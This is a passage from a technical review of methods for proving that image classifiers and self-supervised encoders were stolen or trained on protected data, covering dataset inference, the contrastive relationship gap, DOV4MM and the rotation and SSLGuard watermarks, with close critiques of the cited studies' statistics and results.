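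The weights therefore keep a trace of the noise in every training example. This trace puts the training examples further from the boundary than unseen ones, by Dσ² on average. For an innocent model the average gap between private and public examples is zero, but the verifier measures only k examples of each kind, so the measured gap varies around zero. Szyller and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution with variance 2mDσ⁴/k. They place the cut-off halfway between innocent and stolen, at Dσ²/2, and obtain

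$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The variance σ² cancels out.

When D = 10 and m = 50,000, revealing k = 10 private examples makes the fraction 10/632, or about 0.016, and the false-positive rate about 0.49, hardly better than a coin toss. With k = 10,000, the fraction is 0.5 and the rate is about 0.31. Even if the owner reveals all 50,000, the formula gives a rate of 0.13.

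Maini and colleagues calculated that their test would almost never err in this setting, using D = 900 and the same m. The formula also gives a near-zero error rate if the verifier uses the whole training set (k = m), but it gives a false-positive rate of 0.44 if the owner reveals only ten examples, even with D = 900.

A larger D would help, but Szyller and colleagues argue that it would make the classifier inaccurate, because the noise would overwhelm the signal. They assume that the signal's length is at most 1/√m and that σ² is above 1/(10√m). Accuracy is then at most Φ(10/√D), which is 99.9% for D = 10 but only 62% for D = 1,000. The argument applies only to data that meet these assumptions. With a stronger signal, a classifier can be accurate even when D is large.

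The owner could instead reveal more examples, but that would reduce privacy. A hospital or an insurer may not be allowed to send thousands of records to a company it suspects of theft. Cryptographic methods can hide the owner's queries from the suspect, but only if the suspect agrees to change its software.

The linear model explains the half-split experiment poorly. Its false positives come from sampling noise and become rarer as k grows, whereas the evidence against the real innocent model became stronger. In practice, dataset inference also uses a t-test rather than the halfway cut-off. In the linear model, a t-test at the 1% level would flag only about 1% of innocent models, however few examples the owner revealed. Revealing too few would mostly cause the owner to miss thefts.

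### The theorem for neural networks

A further theorem covers networks with many layers. Szyller and colleagues prove that if two networks of the same design are trained on separate datasets from the same distribution, then with probability at least one half, their expected margins (their distances from the boundary) differ by at most a small number ε. Because this result does not depend on the number of revealed images, they conclude that revealing more data cannot bring the probability of false positives below one half.

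That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. If two models have nearly the same margins, the test cannot tell them apart, but it could clear both rather than flag both. False positives follow only if the owner has also made sure that the test flags the victim.

The proof also relies on the strong assumption that both networks have the same weights, apart from random noise small enough to keep their outputs close together. Networks trained separately from different random starting points usually end up with very different weights, so the experiments are much better evidence of false positives than the theorem is. The experiments also showed a difference between the two models. On CIFAR100, the score gap was 1.80 for the victim and 0.32 for the innocent model. A verifier who required a minimum gap might have cleared the innocent model, but would perhaps also have missed copies that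 carry a weaker trace than the victim.

### How a thief can hide

The classifier version can also miss a theft. Szyller and colleagues imagined a thief who steals the private dataset and uses it for adversarial training, a standard way to make classifiers harder to fool. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to make the model err, so the model learns to give the same answer despite small changes. This changes the distances that Blind Walk measures.

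The score gap fell from 1.59 to 0.12 on CIFAR10 and from 1.58 to 0.11 on CIFAR100. The p-values rose to 0.15 and 0.43, so the test no longer found evidence of theft. Accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR100, though Szyller and colleagues note that newer forms of adversarial training lose less accuracy. They also let the verifier take up to 200 steps instead of 50, but the test still did not detect the theft.

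They chose this thief because a model trained on the private images themselves should be the hardest to hide. They expect the same trick to work for someone who copies a model by querying it, but they did not test this. They make no claim about direct copies, because a thief who has only the model's weights may lack the data for adversarial training.

### Whether encoders have the same problem

An encoder has no decision boundary, so neither Blind Walk nor the two theorems apply to it directly. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless state that the encoder version of dataset inference has high false-positive rates for encoders trained independently on similar data. As evidence, they cite *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

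That paper is about a watermark for image classifiers and text generators, and it does not test dataset inference on classifiers or encoders. In a background passage, Shao and colleagues name the classifier and encoder versions together and remark that dataset inference "may make misjudgments". Their only source is the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, whose experiment used the ResNet and VGG classifiers, so the citation provides no evidence about encoders.

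The encoder version should probably do better on this point. In the protocol of Dziedzic and colleagues, the arbitrator splits the owner's images at random before training, so the private and unseen images should not differ systematically. The verifier also fits a new statistical model to each suspect, instead of reusing a detector trained on the victim. These two choices remove both suspected causes of the classifier version's errors. An encoder trained on new images from the same source should therefore not favour the private images, and the test should flag it about as often as the significance level allows. But this is only an argument from the design, and repeating the half-split with encoders would check it directly.

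The adversarial training result suggests a weakness that encoders may share. Szyller and colleagues point out that an ownership test has less to detect when a model generalises better or resists small changes to its input, and contrastive training already teaches an encoder to ignore many alterations of an image.

### Private data from a shared source

A defender of dataset inference could object that the half-split is artificial, because a company's private data may be unlike anyone else's, and then no innocent competitor would train on the same distribution. Szyller and colleagues accept that the method may suit an owner whose data are unique, but they doubt that an owner can usually guarantee this. They give the example of two companies that buy training data from the same vendor, which generates synthetic records for each client, such as financial data for a region. Each company's records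 are private, yet both datasets come from the same distribution. Companies that work independently on the same narrow problem can also have data from the same distribution, even without a shared vendor.

Setting aside a random sample before training matters even more when an owner's data is distinctive, because nobody else can supply unseen images of the same kind.

A random sample does not help if the vendor sold some of the same images to both companies. The competitor's model would then have trained on part of the owner's dataset, so even a perfect test could flag it, although the competitor paid for every image.

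## The retest on public ImageNet encoders, and what a data-use test can show

Xie and colleagues repeated the half-split experiment with encoders, using the density test of Dziedzic and colleagues as a baseline for their own test. They designed their test for a different case, in which someone has published a dataset for academic use only and suspects that a company trained an encoder on it anyway. The dataset's owner can send images to the company's encoder and read the vectors, but knows nothing about its architecture or training.

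### The contrastive relationship gap

A contrastive encoder learns to return similar vectors for altered views of the same training image, so those vectors should be slightly more similar than the ones it returns for views of an image it was not trained on. Xie and colleagues call this difference the contrastive relationship gap and measure it in two ways.

The unary measure is the average similarity between altered views of the same image, taken over a set of images D:

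$$U(D) = \underset{x,\; m<n}{\mathrm{average}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(T_m(x)),\, f(T_n(x))\big)$$

Here f is the encoder, sim is cosine similarity, and T_m is the m-th round of random alterations. *EncoderMI* (2021) had already used such similarities to guess whether a single image was in an encoder's training set.

The binary measure concerns pairs of different images. Their similarity should stay about the same when both images are altered, at least if the encoder knows them from training:

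$$B(D) = -\underset{i<j,\; m<n}{\mathrm{average}}\ \big|s_m(i,j) - s_n(i,j)\big|, \qquad s_m(i,j) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(T_m(x_i)),\, f(T_m(x_j))\big)$$

If a dog and a truck have a similarity of 0.30 in one round and 0.34 in the next, the pair contributes 0.04. Because of the minus sign, a higher B means more stable similarities.

The alterations are random crops with changes of colour and orientation. Each image gets two large crops, covering at least 40% of the picture, and six small ones. The verifier computes both measures for large crops, for small crops and for large against small, then adds the three results. On a public encoder trained with DINO, a contrastive method that needs no non-matching pairs, the unary measure alone gave p = 0.02, the binary measure alone gave p = 0.003, and the two together gave p = 0.0004. With large crops only, the test did not flag the encoder (p = 0.06).

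### The shadow encoder and the paired test

The gap is the score of the published images minus the score of images the owner has kept private. A positive gap may mean that the encoder trained on the published images, or only that those images are easier, with big central objects that stay in view when the image is cropped. To tell which, the owner trains a second encoder, the shadow encoder, on unrelated images and measures the same gap with it.

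1. The owner draws a small random sample of published images and another of private ones.
2. The owner runs both samples through the suspect and the shadow encoder and computes the unary and binary gaps for each.
3. The owner repeats this 30 or 50 times with new samples.
4. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the suspect's gaps exceed the shadow's gaps on the same samples. If p is below 0.05, the owner concludes that the suspect trained on the published images.

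This corrects for an uneven split between published and private images, which the density test cannot do. But the correction works only if the shadow encoder responds to easy images much as an innocent suspect would. In the ImageNet experiments, the shadow was a small network trained on images of house numbers, while the suspects were larger networks trained on photographs from a thousand categories.

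The test also has a tuning factor, a, by which the verifier multiplies every positive difference before adding up the differences. The factor matters only when some differences are negative, because otherwise it cancels out of the t-test. Xie and colleagues set it to 10,000 for CIFAR10, 0.1 for ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes), 1 for ImageNet and 5 for fine-tuned encoders. They found that the best value depends on the datasets, but they give no rule for choosing it. An owner could try several values on a suspect and report whichever gave the lowest p-value, so an arbitrator would have to set the value of a beforehand.

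### The half-split, repeated with encoders

Xie and colleagues split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves, treated one half as the protected dataset, and used the official test images as the private ones. They paired each of five contrastive algorithms with two architectures and trained every combination on four sets of images: the protected half, the whole training set, the other half, and an unrelated dataset. This gave 20 encoders trained on the protected data and 20 that were not. They did the same with ImageNette.

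Specificity in the table is the share of innocent encoders that a test clears, or one minus the false-positive rate.

| Test | CIFAR10: sensitivity | CIFAR10: specificity | ImageNette: sensitivity | ImageNette: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density test | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| EncoderMI, adapted | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Contrastive relationship gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On CIFAR10 the new test separated guilty encoders from innocent ones well. The highest p-value for a guilty encoder was 0.03, and the lowest for an innocent one was 0.24. The ImageNette figures are harder to trust. The appendix has a separate table of p-values for each dataset, but the two are identical for all three tests. They match the CIFAR10 summary but not the ImageNette one, so somebody probably pasted the CIFAR10 values into the ImageNette table.

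In the experiments with classifiers, dataset inference flagged innocent models trained on the other half. The CIFAR10 results are good evidence that the density test does not share this fault. It flagged none of the ten encoders trained on the other half, and their p-values ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.50, about what chance would produce in averages of three trials. But ten encoders are few, and zero errors in ten is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the new test.

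Some of the density test's misses on CIFAR10 would almost never happen by chance. Eight of the 20 guilty encoders, including all four trained with MoCo v3, had an average p-value of 0.97 or more, which means their protected images scored clearly *lower* than the unseen ones. The same images produced no such gap in the innocent encoders, so training apparently did leave a trace in these eight, but in the opposite direction from the one the test checks. Perhaps contrastive training spreads the training images apart, leaving them in thinner parts of the cloud. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the eight used SimSiam, which only pulls matching views together.

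### Ten encoders that anyone can download

Xie and colleagues then tested ten public encoders trained on ImageNet. All ten are guilty by their definition, so every p-value should be below 0.05.

| Algorithm | Architecture | Density test | Contrastive relationship gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet50 | 0.15 | 10⁻³ |
| BYOL | ResNet50 | 0.91 | 10⁻³ |
| SimSiam | ResNet50 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁴ |
| SwAV | ResNet50 | 0.88 | 10⁻⁴ |
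| MoCo v3 | ResNet50 | 0.51 | 10⁻³ |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-S/16 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ |
| MoCo v3 | ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ |
| DINO | ResNet50 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ |
| DINO | ViT-S/16 | 0.99 | 10⁻³ |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 10⁻³ |

The density test missed all ten encoders, and the new test caught all ten using samples amounting to about 0.1% of ImageNet. But the experiment included no innocent encoder. A large encoder trained on other photographs might also show a bigger gap than a small shadow encoder trained on house numbers, so the test might flag it too. The ImageNet results therefore measure the new test's sensitivity at this scale, but not its false-positive rate.

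### A public SimSiam encoder with two very different p-values

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues applied the density test to a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet and obtained a p-value of 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴. The retest of a SimSiam encoder with the same architecture and training data gave a p-value of 0.56.

| | 2022 experiment | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the encoder | Released by SimSiam's authors | MMSelfSup, an open-source model collection |
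| Training images used | 100,000 for fitting, 100,000 for scoring | Not reported, apparently the whole training set |
| Mixture | 50 components, diagonal covariances | Not reported |
| Normalisation | Each coordinate standardised, then length one | Not reported |
| Tuning | On this encoder and one with random weights | Not reported |
| p-value | 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.56 |

The two encoders may differ in how long or how well their makers trained them, and so in how much they overfit. This alone seems unlikely to explain the conflict, since the two studies' results also conflict for SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR10. The p-value was 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² in 2022, against 0.43 and 0.97 in the retest. Those encoders had different architectures, but the retest trained its encoders for 800 epochs, compared with 200 in the 2022 experiment, which should have made overfitting easier to detect in the retest.

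Sample size is also a poor explanation. If the retest used all of ImageNet's training images, it had more data than the original experiment, which should make a real gap easier to find.

Tuning looks like a more promising explanation, because Dziedzic and colleagues had tuned the test on the same encoder that gave the low p-value. If the direction of the gap depends on the normalisation or the number of components, tuning would favour settings that gave the expected direction. Xie and colleagues had little reason to tune a rival method with the same care. Their density results are also unstable. They report p = 0.15 for a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet in the main comparison, but p = 1 for one of the same description in the table of running times.

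Nobody can apply the 2022 protocol's random split to an encoder that someone else has already trained and released, so both studies must have relied on ImageNet's official division into training and validation images. If that division is uneven, it could also have affected either result.

The two papers don't show which of these causes matters most. Running the density test with the 2022 settings and the same images on both SimSiam encoders would at least separate the effect of the encoder from that of the settings. Until somebody does this, the very small p-values from 2022 are weak evidence that the test would work on an encoder it wasn't tuned for.

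### Fine-tuning, evasion and running time

Xie and colleagues also took a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, added a classifier and trained the whole network on CIFAR10 or CIFAR100. The verifier could now see only the class probabilities that the network output.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | CIFAR10: p-value | CIFAR10: accuracy | CIFAR100: p-value | CIFAR100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10⁻⁴ | 87% | 10⁻⁶ | 44% |
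| 100 | 10⁻³ | 88% | 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 150 | 10⁻⁸ | 88% | 10⁻⁵ | 63% |
| 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 89% | 10⁻³ | 66% |

The trace was still detectable after 200 epochs, whereas the 2022 density test no longer detected one after 25. The comparison isn't fair, because the 2022 experiment started from an extracted copy that had never trained directly on the protected images. The 2025 experiment also had no innocent classifier. Class probabilities behave differently from ordinary representations, and Xie and colleagues raised the tuning factor to 5 for these tests, so their error-free results on unmodified encoders don't apply here.

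Two other attempts at evasion failed. Stopping the training early raised the p-value for one CIFAR10 encoder from 10⁻¹² to 0.01, still below the threshold. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single image, raised the p-value for one SimCLR encoder from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴, though the privacy setting was loose (ε = 50; smaller values mean stronger protection).

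One run of the new test on ImageNet took 293 seconds on a single graphics processor, against 10,014 seconds for the density test. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the density test having to process the entire dataset, but it can run on part of it, as the 2022 experiment did with 200,000 training images. With those and the 50,000 validation images, the density test would take roughly 2,000 seconds if its running time is proportional to the number of images. That is still about seven times as long as the new test, although the 293 seconds presumably exclude training the shadow encoder, which the owner can reuse for other suspects.

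### Encoders that learn by filling in gaps

Many recent encoders learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, a method called masked image modelling, instead of by contrastive learning. This method does not directly reward an encoder for producing similar vectors for altered views of the same image. The contrastive relationship gap failed on two public encoders trained this way on ImageNet, using MAE, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.44 even after Xie and colleagues added random masking to the alterations.

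In July 2025 Xie and colleagues published a separate test for masked models, DOV4MM. It rests on the idea that a model's vectors for the hidden parts of an image are easier to reconstruct if the model trained on that image. The owner takes 20,000 of the published images and trains a decoder, a small network that receives the suspect's output for a partly hidden image and predicts its output for the full one. The reconstruction error for an image x is

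$$R(x) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\Big(g\big(f(x_{\text{masked}})\big)_h - f(x)_h\Big)^2$$

where f is the suspect, g the decoder and H the set of hidden positions in the output. The owner then compares the error on the remaining published images with the error on private ones. If the private images are significantly harder, the test flags the suspect. It needs no shadow encoder. If the suspect returns only a classifier's raw class scores, with no separate vectors for the patches of an image, the owner can measure the error over the whole output instead.

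Before the comparison, the owner subtracts the error on the decoder's own training images from both sides. In a paired t-test this changes nothing:

$$(R_{\text{private}} - R_{\text{decoder}}) - (R_{\text{published}} - R_{\text{decoder}}) = R_{\text{private}} - R_{\text{published}}$$

But Xie and colleagues report that the test detected one encoder with the subtraction (p = 0.03) and did not detect it without the subtraction. The code in their appendix calls a function for unpaired samples, which may explain the difference.

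They compared the method with three others on encoders trained on 50 or 100 ImageNet classes. CTRL plants a hidden pattern in some of the published images, and PartCrop compares an encoder's responses to parts of objects.

| Test | Sensitivity, both sets | Specificity, 50 classes | Specificity, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density test | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CTRL | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PartCrop | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
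| DOV4MM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The PartCrop specificities conflict with the detailed p-values, which imply 0.83 and 0.78. CTRL flagged everything because an encoder tends to give similar vectors to images that share a fixed pattern, whether or not its training data contained the pattern.

DOV4MM also flagged all 14 public encoders trained on the whole of ImageNet, with p-values from 10⁻⁶ to 0.03. It still worked after 50 more epochs of masked training on pictures of food or places, and it worked on the class scores of classifiers built on the encoders. Xie and colleagues describe the classifier experiment as fine-tuning on a downstream task, but they trained only the added classification layer, so the encoder did not change. One run of DOV4MM took 353 seconds, compared with 10,034 seconds for the density test.

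The innocent cases were easier than those in the contrastive study. The protected dataset was a collection of food pictures, everyday scenes or places that the suspect had never seen, never the other half of the suspect's own dataset. The p-values for these cases are suspiciously high. Of the 42 in the main ImageNet experiment, 40 were above 0.9, whereas an unbiased test would spread them evenly between 0 and 1. Something other than training made the private images easier to reconstruct than the published ones. This bias made false accusations less likely in these datasets, but a bias in the other direction would cause them.

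### Using the data and taking the encoder

Xie and colleagues consider an encoder guilty if it trained on the protected images, regardless of how its maker trained it. That definition is right for the owner of a dataset but wrong for the owner of an encoder. If the makers of the three DINO encoders accused the makers of the other seven public encoders of theft, the test would return a p-value of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ in all seven cases. But those encoders came from other algorithms applied to the same public images, and their makers did not need DINO's weights or outputs.

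No threshold would fix this, because the test correctly detects that the seven encoders trained on ImageNet. A more sensitive test would flag them with even more confidence.

The owner of an encoder often doesn't own the data it was trained on. A company that trains an encoder on ImageNet gains no rights over the pictures, and may have broken the terms under which it received them. If it then used a data test against a rival, the result would support somebody else's complaint and would also count against the company.

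With private data, the result comes closer to showing theft. If a rival's encoder carries traces of images the owner never released, the rival would have to explain them, but it may have obtained the images and not the encoder. The owner would need separate evidence of copying, such as a high cosine score between the two encoders' vectors. Xie and colleagues did not test copies made by extraction, so it is unknown whether such copies also show the victim's contrastive relationship gap.

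Dataset inference began as a defence against model theft, but researchers now often use it only to show that a model was trained on particular data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, describes it as a way to determine whether a model's training included a given dataset.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) doubt that such tests can prove even that much. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, they argue that a convincing proof needs a known, low false-positive rate. To measure it, the accuser would need models trained exactly like the suspect but without the disputed data. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training set, and retraining a large model many times costs too much. The half-split comes close to this for small encoders, but on ImageNet, a single shadow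 encoder with a different architecture and training data is a poor substitute.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder kinds of proof: planting special test examples in the data before release, watermarking the data, and getting the model to reproduce parts of the data. Not every data watermark is reliable, though. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the CTRL pattern, adapted as a data watermark for contrastive encoders, flagged nine of 18 innocent encoders. Even a flawless mark in the data would not identify a stolen encoder, because any encoder trained on the marked images picks up the mark.

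## Rotation prediction and SSLGuard: watermarks meant to survive copying by query

An owner can avoid that confusion by watermarking the encoder instead of the data. A rival's encoder trained independently on the same pictures won't contain the watermark, while a copy of the stolen weights will. However, a thief who copies the encoder by querying it usually doesn't reproduce the watermark.

### Why extraction removes a watermark

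The usual watermark is a special response to images that carry a secret trigger. The thief doesn't know the trigger, so none of the images he sends carry it, and he never sees the special response. His copy learns to match the victim encoder on ordinary images, but nothing in its training determines how it responds to the trigger.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is to answer 1 if two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. Its owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. This network does both:

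$$\hat y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

R keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, and the answer is 1 when the total is positive. For ordinary inputs the total is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as the task requires. When x₂ is −1, the total is x₁, so the network gives the watermark's answer, 1.

Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on the network's outputs for ordinary inputs. For those inputs the copy computes 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which is nearly right. But when x₂ is −1, R sets the middle term to 0, so the total is at most −0.04 and the copy outputs 0. The copy therefore lacks the watermark, even though the term that carried it in the original network, R(x₂ + 2), also contributed to every ordinary output.

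Larger classifiers behave the same way. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, trained watermarked models on four datasets, each with 50 triggers and a randomly chosen label for each trigger. They mainly studied classifiers that store one very long vector per class, with ordinary neural networks for comparison. On average, the neural networks gave the chosen label for at least 49.7 of the 50 triggers, even after further training on new data. Copies trained on the networks' answers agreed with them on 91% to 99% of predictions but matched only 3.0 to 7.7 triggers, about as many as random guessing would match. None of the study's 48 copies, of either kind of classifier, passed the ownership test.

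Jia and colleagues designed a classifier watermark to survive extraction. They train the model to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the class that the trigger should produce, so that a copy can't learn the class without also learning the trigger. Copies stolen from their models gave the chosen answer on more than 38% of triggered inputs on average, against less than 10% for an ordinary watermark. The method needs a target class, which an encoder doesn't have. Of the two encoder watermarks described next, one puts the mark into the vectors for all images, while the other has the owner simulate the theft when embedding the mark.

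### Hiding a rotation detector in the vectors

In their paper on extraction, Dziedzic and colleagues start from the fact that contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore certain alterations of an image. The owner secretly picks an alteration outside that list and trains the encoder to reveal it. They chose rotation:

1. For every training image, the owner makes two extra views, one rotated by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees and one by an angle between 180 and 360.
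2. A small network, the augmentation predictor, receives the encoder's vector for a view and guesses which half of the circle the angle came from.
3. The owner trains the encoder and the predictor together, on this task and the contrastive one at once.
4. To test a suspect, the owner rotates some training images in the same way, sends them to the suspect and passes the returned vectors to the predictor.
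5. A t-test checks whether the predictor guesses right more often than it does with an independent encoder, where it is right about half the time.

The procedure needs access to the encoder's representations because the predictor takes vectors as input. The table shows how often the predictor was right on copies made with 50,000 queries. The columns correspond to three losses that a thief might use to match the victim's vectors: mean squared error, a soft nearest-neighbour loss, and InfoNCE.

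| Images the thief sent | Squared error | Nearest-neighbour | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 58.8% | 57.1% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR10, unaltered | 61.0% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR10, usual SimCLR alterations | 59.8% | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR10, usual alterations and rotations | 76.5% | 78.5% | 63.2% |

The watermark passes to the copies, but only weakly unless the thief rotates the images he sends. This is presumably because upright photographs reveal little about how the victim's vectors change with rotation. The watermark also doesn't reliably get stronger when the thief sends more images. With SVHN images, the rate fluctuated between 54.5% and 59.5% as queries increased from 10,000 to 70,000.

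The smallest p-value is 1.27 × 10⁻²¹, for a gap of 11 percentage points on CIFAR10. But a gap of six to eleven points is convincing only if independent encoders always stay close to 50%, and Dziedzic and colleagues appear to have measured just one. With 10,000 test views, the standard error of a rate near 50% is half a percentage point, so an independent encoder that scored 52% would be judged stolen at any usual threshold.

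### Do honest encoders ignore rotation?

Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that their defence depends on two strong assumptions: encoders that weren't stolen don't reveal the private alteration, and the thief can't guess and remove it without practically training an encoder from scratch.

The assumption about honest encoders was already doubtful for rotation. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) found in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* that SimCLR learned worse features when trained to ignore quarter turns and better ones when trained to predict them. Adding rotation prediction brought SimCLR to 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. An honest competitor therefore has a good reason to train for rotation prediction, which the owner treats as a secret. Dangovski and colleagues also mention earlier work that used rotation prediction to evaluate ordinary contrastive encoders,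 which suggests that those encoders also keep some information about orientation.

The independent encoder probably scored only 50% because the predictor learned to detect rotation from the victim's coordinates, which an extracted copy shares. An independent encoder might record orientation well, but in coordinates this predictor can't use.

If that is right, the secret rotation contributes little to detecting a copy. A cat-and-dog classifier trained on the victim's vectors should also beat chance on a copy but not on an independent encoder. The cosine score, which compares the two encoders' vectors directly, relies on the same match in coordinates and requires no change to the victim's encoder.

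The predictor depends on the victim's coordinates, so a thief can probably defeat the rotation test, like the cosine score, by shuffling the numbers in each vector. The owner could respond by training a new predictor on the suspect's vectors, but that predictor would also succeed on any encoder that was not stolen but whose vectors contain information about rotation.

### The 2026 retest

Jiang and colleagues tested the rotation watermark on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10 to compare it with their own method. The test clearly detected the watermark before any attempt to remove it.

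| State of the encoder | p-value |
|---|---|
| Watermarked, unaltered | 1.67 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Fine-tuned on CIFAR10, CINIC-10 or STL-10 | 1.00 in all three cases |
| Pruned | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 images removed the watermark. Pruning 75% of the weights also removed it, according to the paper's text, though its results table gives 70%. Dziedzic and colleagues had expected removal to take a thief about as much effort as training from scratch, and the fine-tuning result contradicts that.

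The four p-values of exactly 1.00 are a little odd. If the watermark had vanished, the predictor would be guessing, and the p-values should be scattered between 0 and 1. The values suggest that the test required a minimum effect, as the test in *ArmSSL* does, in which case a faint trace of the watermark might remain undetected. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how accurate the encoder was after these attacks, so removing the watermark may have made the encoder worse.

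The retest concerns stolen weights, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues designed the watermark for extraction, so it doesn't contradict their finding that the mark passes to copies. But a thief who has extracted a copy can fine-tune it too, and the copy starts with a fainter mark than the victim's encoder.

The watermark also reduced the encoder's accuracy by 14.89 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for Jiang and colleagues' method. Dziedzic and colleagues had expected no loss, but they didn't report a comparison of encoders with and without the mark. Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss to the large amount of data the extra task needs and to a basic conflict between recording rotation and ignoring alterations. The second explanation can't be generally true, since Dangovski and colleagues combined the two aims and got better features. However, they tuned the weight of the rotation task and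 used only quarter turns, so a more carefully designed version of the watermark might reduce accuracy much less.

### SSLGuard's key and decision rule

Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, went back to a secret trigger and tried to make it survive extraction. Their method starts from a finished encoder and fine-tunes it, so the owner doesn't have to train again from scratch. It produces a watermarked encoder, which the owner puts into service, and a secret key with three parts:

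- The verification images are 100 private pictures from five ImageNet classes. The trigger, a pattern that starts as random noise and changes during training, covers 35% of each picture.
- The secret vector is a list of 256 numbers.
- The decoder is a small network with three layers. It turns an encoder's representation, 2,048 numbers in the experiments, into a vector of 256.

To test a suspect encoder, the owner sends it the verification images and runs the outputs through the decoder. An image counts as a match if the cosine similarity between the decoded vector and the secret vector exceeds 0.5. Cong and colleagues call the share of matching images the watermark rate. If it exceeds 50%, the owner declares the encoder stolen. Computing the rate took about two seconds.

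### Rehearsing the theft

Training involves three encoders. The clean encoder C is the owner's original and doesn't change. The watermarked encoder W starts as a copy of C. The shadow encoder S simulates an extracted copy by learning to imitate W on ordinary images.

Cong and colleagues build everything from three losses. For a set of images D, encoders E and E′, the decoder G and the secret vector s:

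$$L_{\text{corr}}(D,E) = -\,\underset{x\in D}{\mathrm{average}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(G(E(x)),\,s\big)$$

$$L_{\text{uncorr}}(D,E) = \Big(\underset{x\in D}{\mathrm{average}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(G(E(x)),\,s\big)\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{match}}(D,E,E') = -\,\underset{x\in D}{\mathrm{average}}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x),\,E'(x)\big)$$

The correlated loss is low when the decoded vectors point towards the secret vector. The uncorrelated loss is low when their average cosine similarity with the secret vector is zero. The matching loss is low when two encoders return similar vectors for the same images.

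Let V be the verification images and O the ordinary images. Cong and colleagues used 50,000 unlabelled photographs from STL-10 for O. Each training round makes three updates in turn.

The shadow encoder copies the watermarked one, without any triggered images:

$$L_{S} = L_{\text{match}}(O,W,S)$$

The trigger and the decoder then change together:

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{key}} ={}& L_{\text{corr}}(V,W) + L_{\text{corr}}(V,S) + L_{\text{uncorr}}(V,C)\\ &+ L_{\text{uncorr}}(O,W) + L_{\text{uncorr}}(O,S) + L_{\text{uncorr}}(O,C)\end{aligned}$$

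The first line requires the watermarked and shadow encoders to produce the secret vector from a triggered image, and the clean encoder not to. The second line requires that none of the three produce it from ordinary images.

Finally, the watermarked encoder changes:

$$L_{W} = L_{\text{match}}(O,C,W) + L_{\text{uncorr}}(O,W) + L_{\text{corr}}(V,W)$$

The matching term keeps the watermarked encoder's vectors close to the clean encoder's, so customers' classifiers still work. The other two terms embed the watermark and keep it out of the vectors for ordinary images.

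The term L_corr(V, S) helps the watermark survive model extraction. The shadow encoder is trained without the trigger, but the owner can still give it triggered images and check its output. If the watermarked encoder produces the secret vector and the shadow encoder doesn't, the owner adjusts the trigger and the decoder until both do. The watermark then relies on behaviour that an encoder learns when it is trained to imitate the watermarked one.

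The uncorrelated loss squares the average cosine instead of averaging the squared cosines, so positive and negative values can cancel. If half of the decoded vectors had a cosine of 0.6 with the secret vector and the other half −0.6, the loss would be zero, although half of the images would count as matches. A low loss therefore doesn't rule out matches from the clean encoder.

### Results on copied and altered encoders

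Cong and colleagues applied SSLGuard to three public ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet. Embedding the watermark took between 10.7 and 17.5 hours on one GPU. The SimCLR encoder lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on four downstream tasks. The MoCo v2 encoder lost 1.1 points on CIFAR10 and gained 1.6 on MNIST.

The table gives the watermark rates. All the extracted copies learned by maximising cosine similarity with the victim's vectors.

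| Encoder under test | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Watermarked encoder, or a direct copy of it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracted with the shadow encoder's images, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Extracted with the shadow encoder's images, ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
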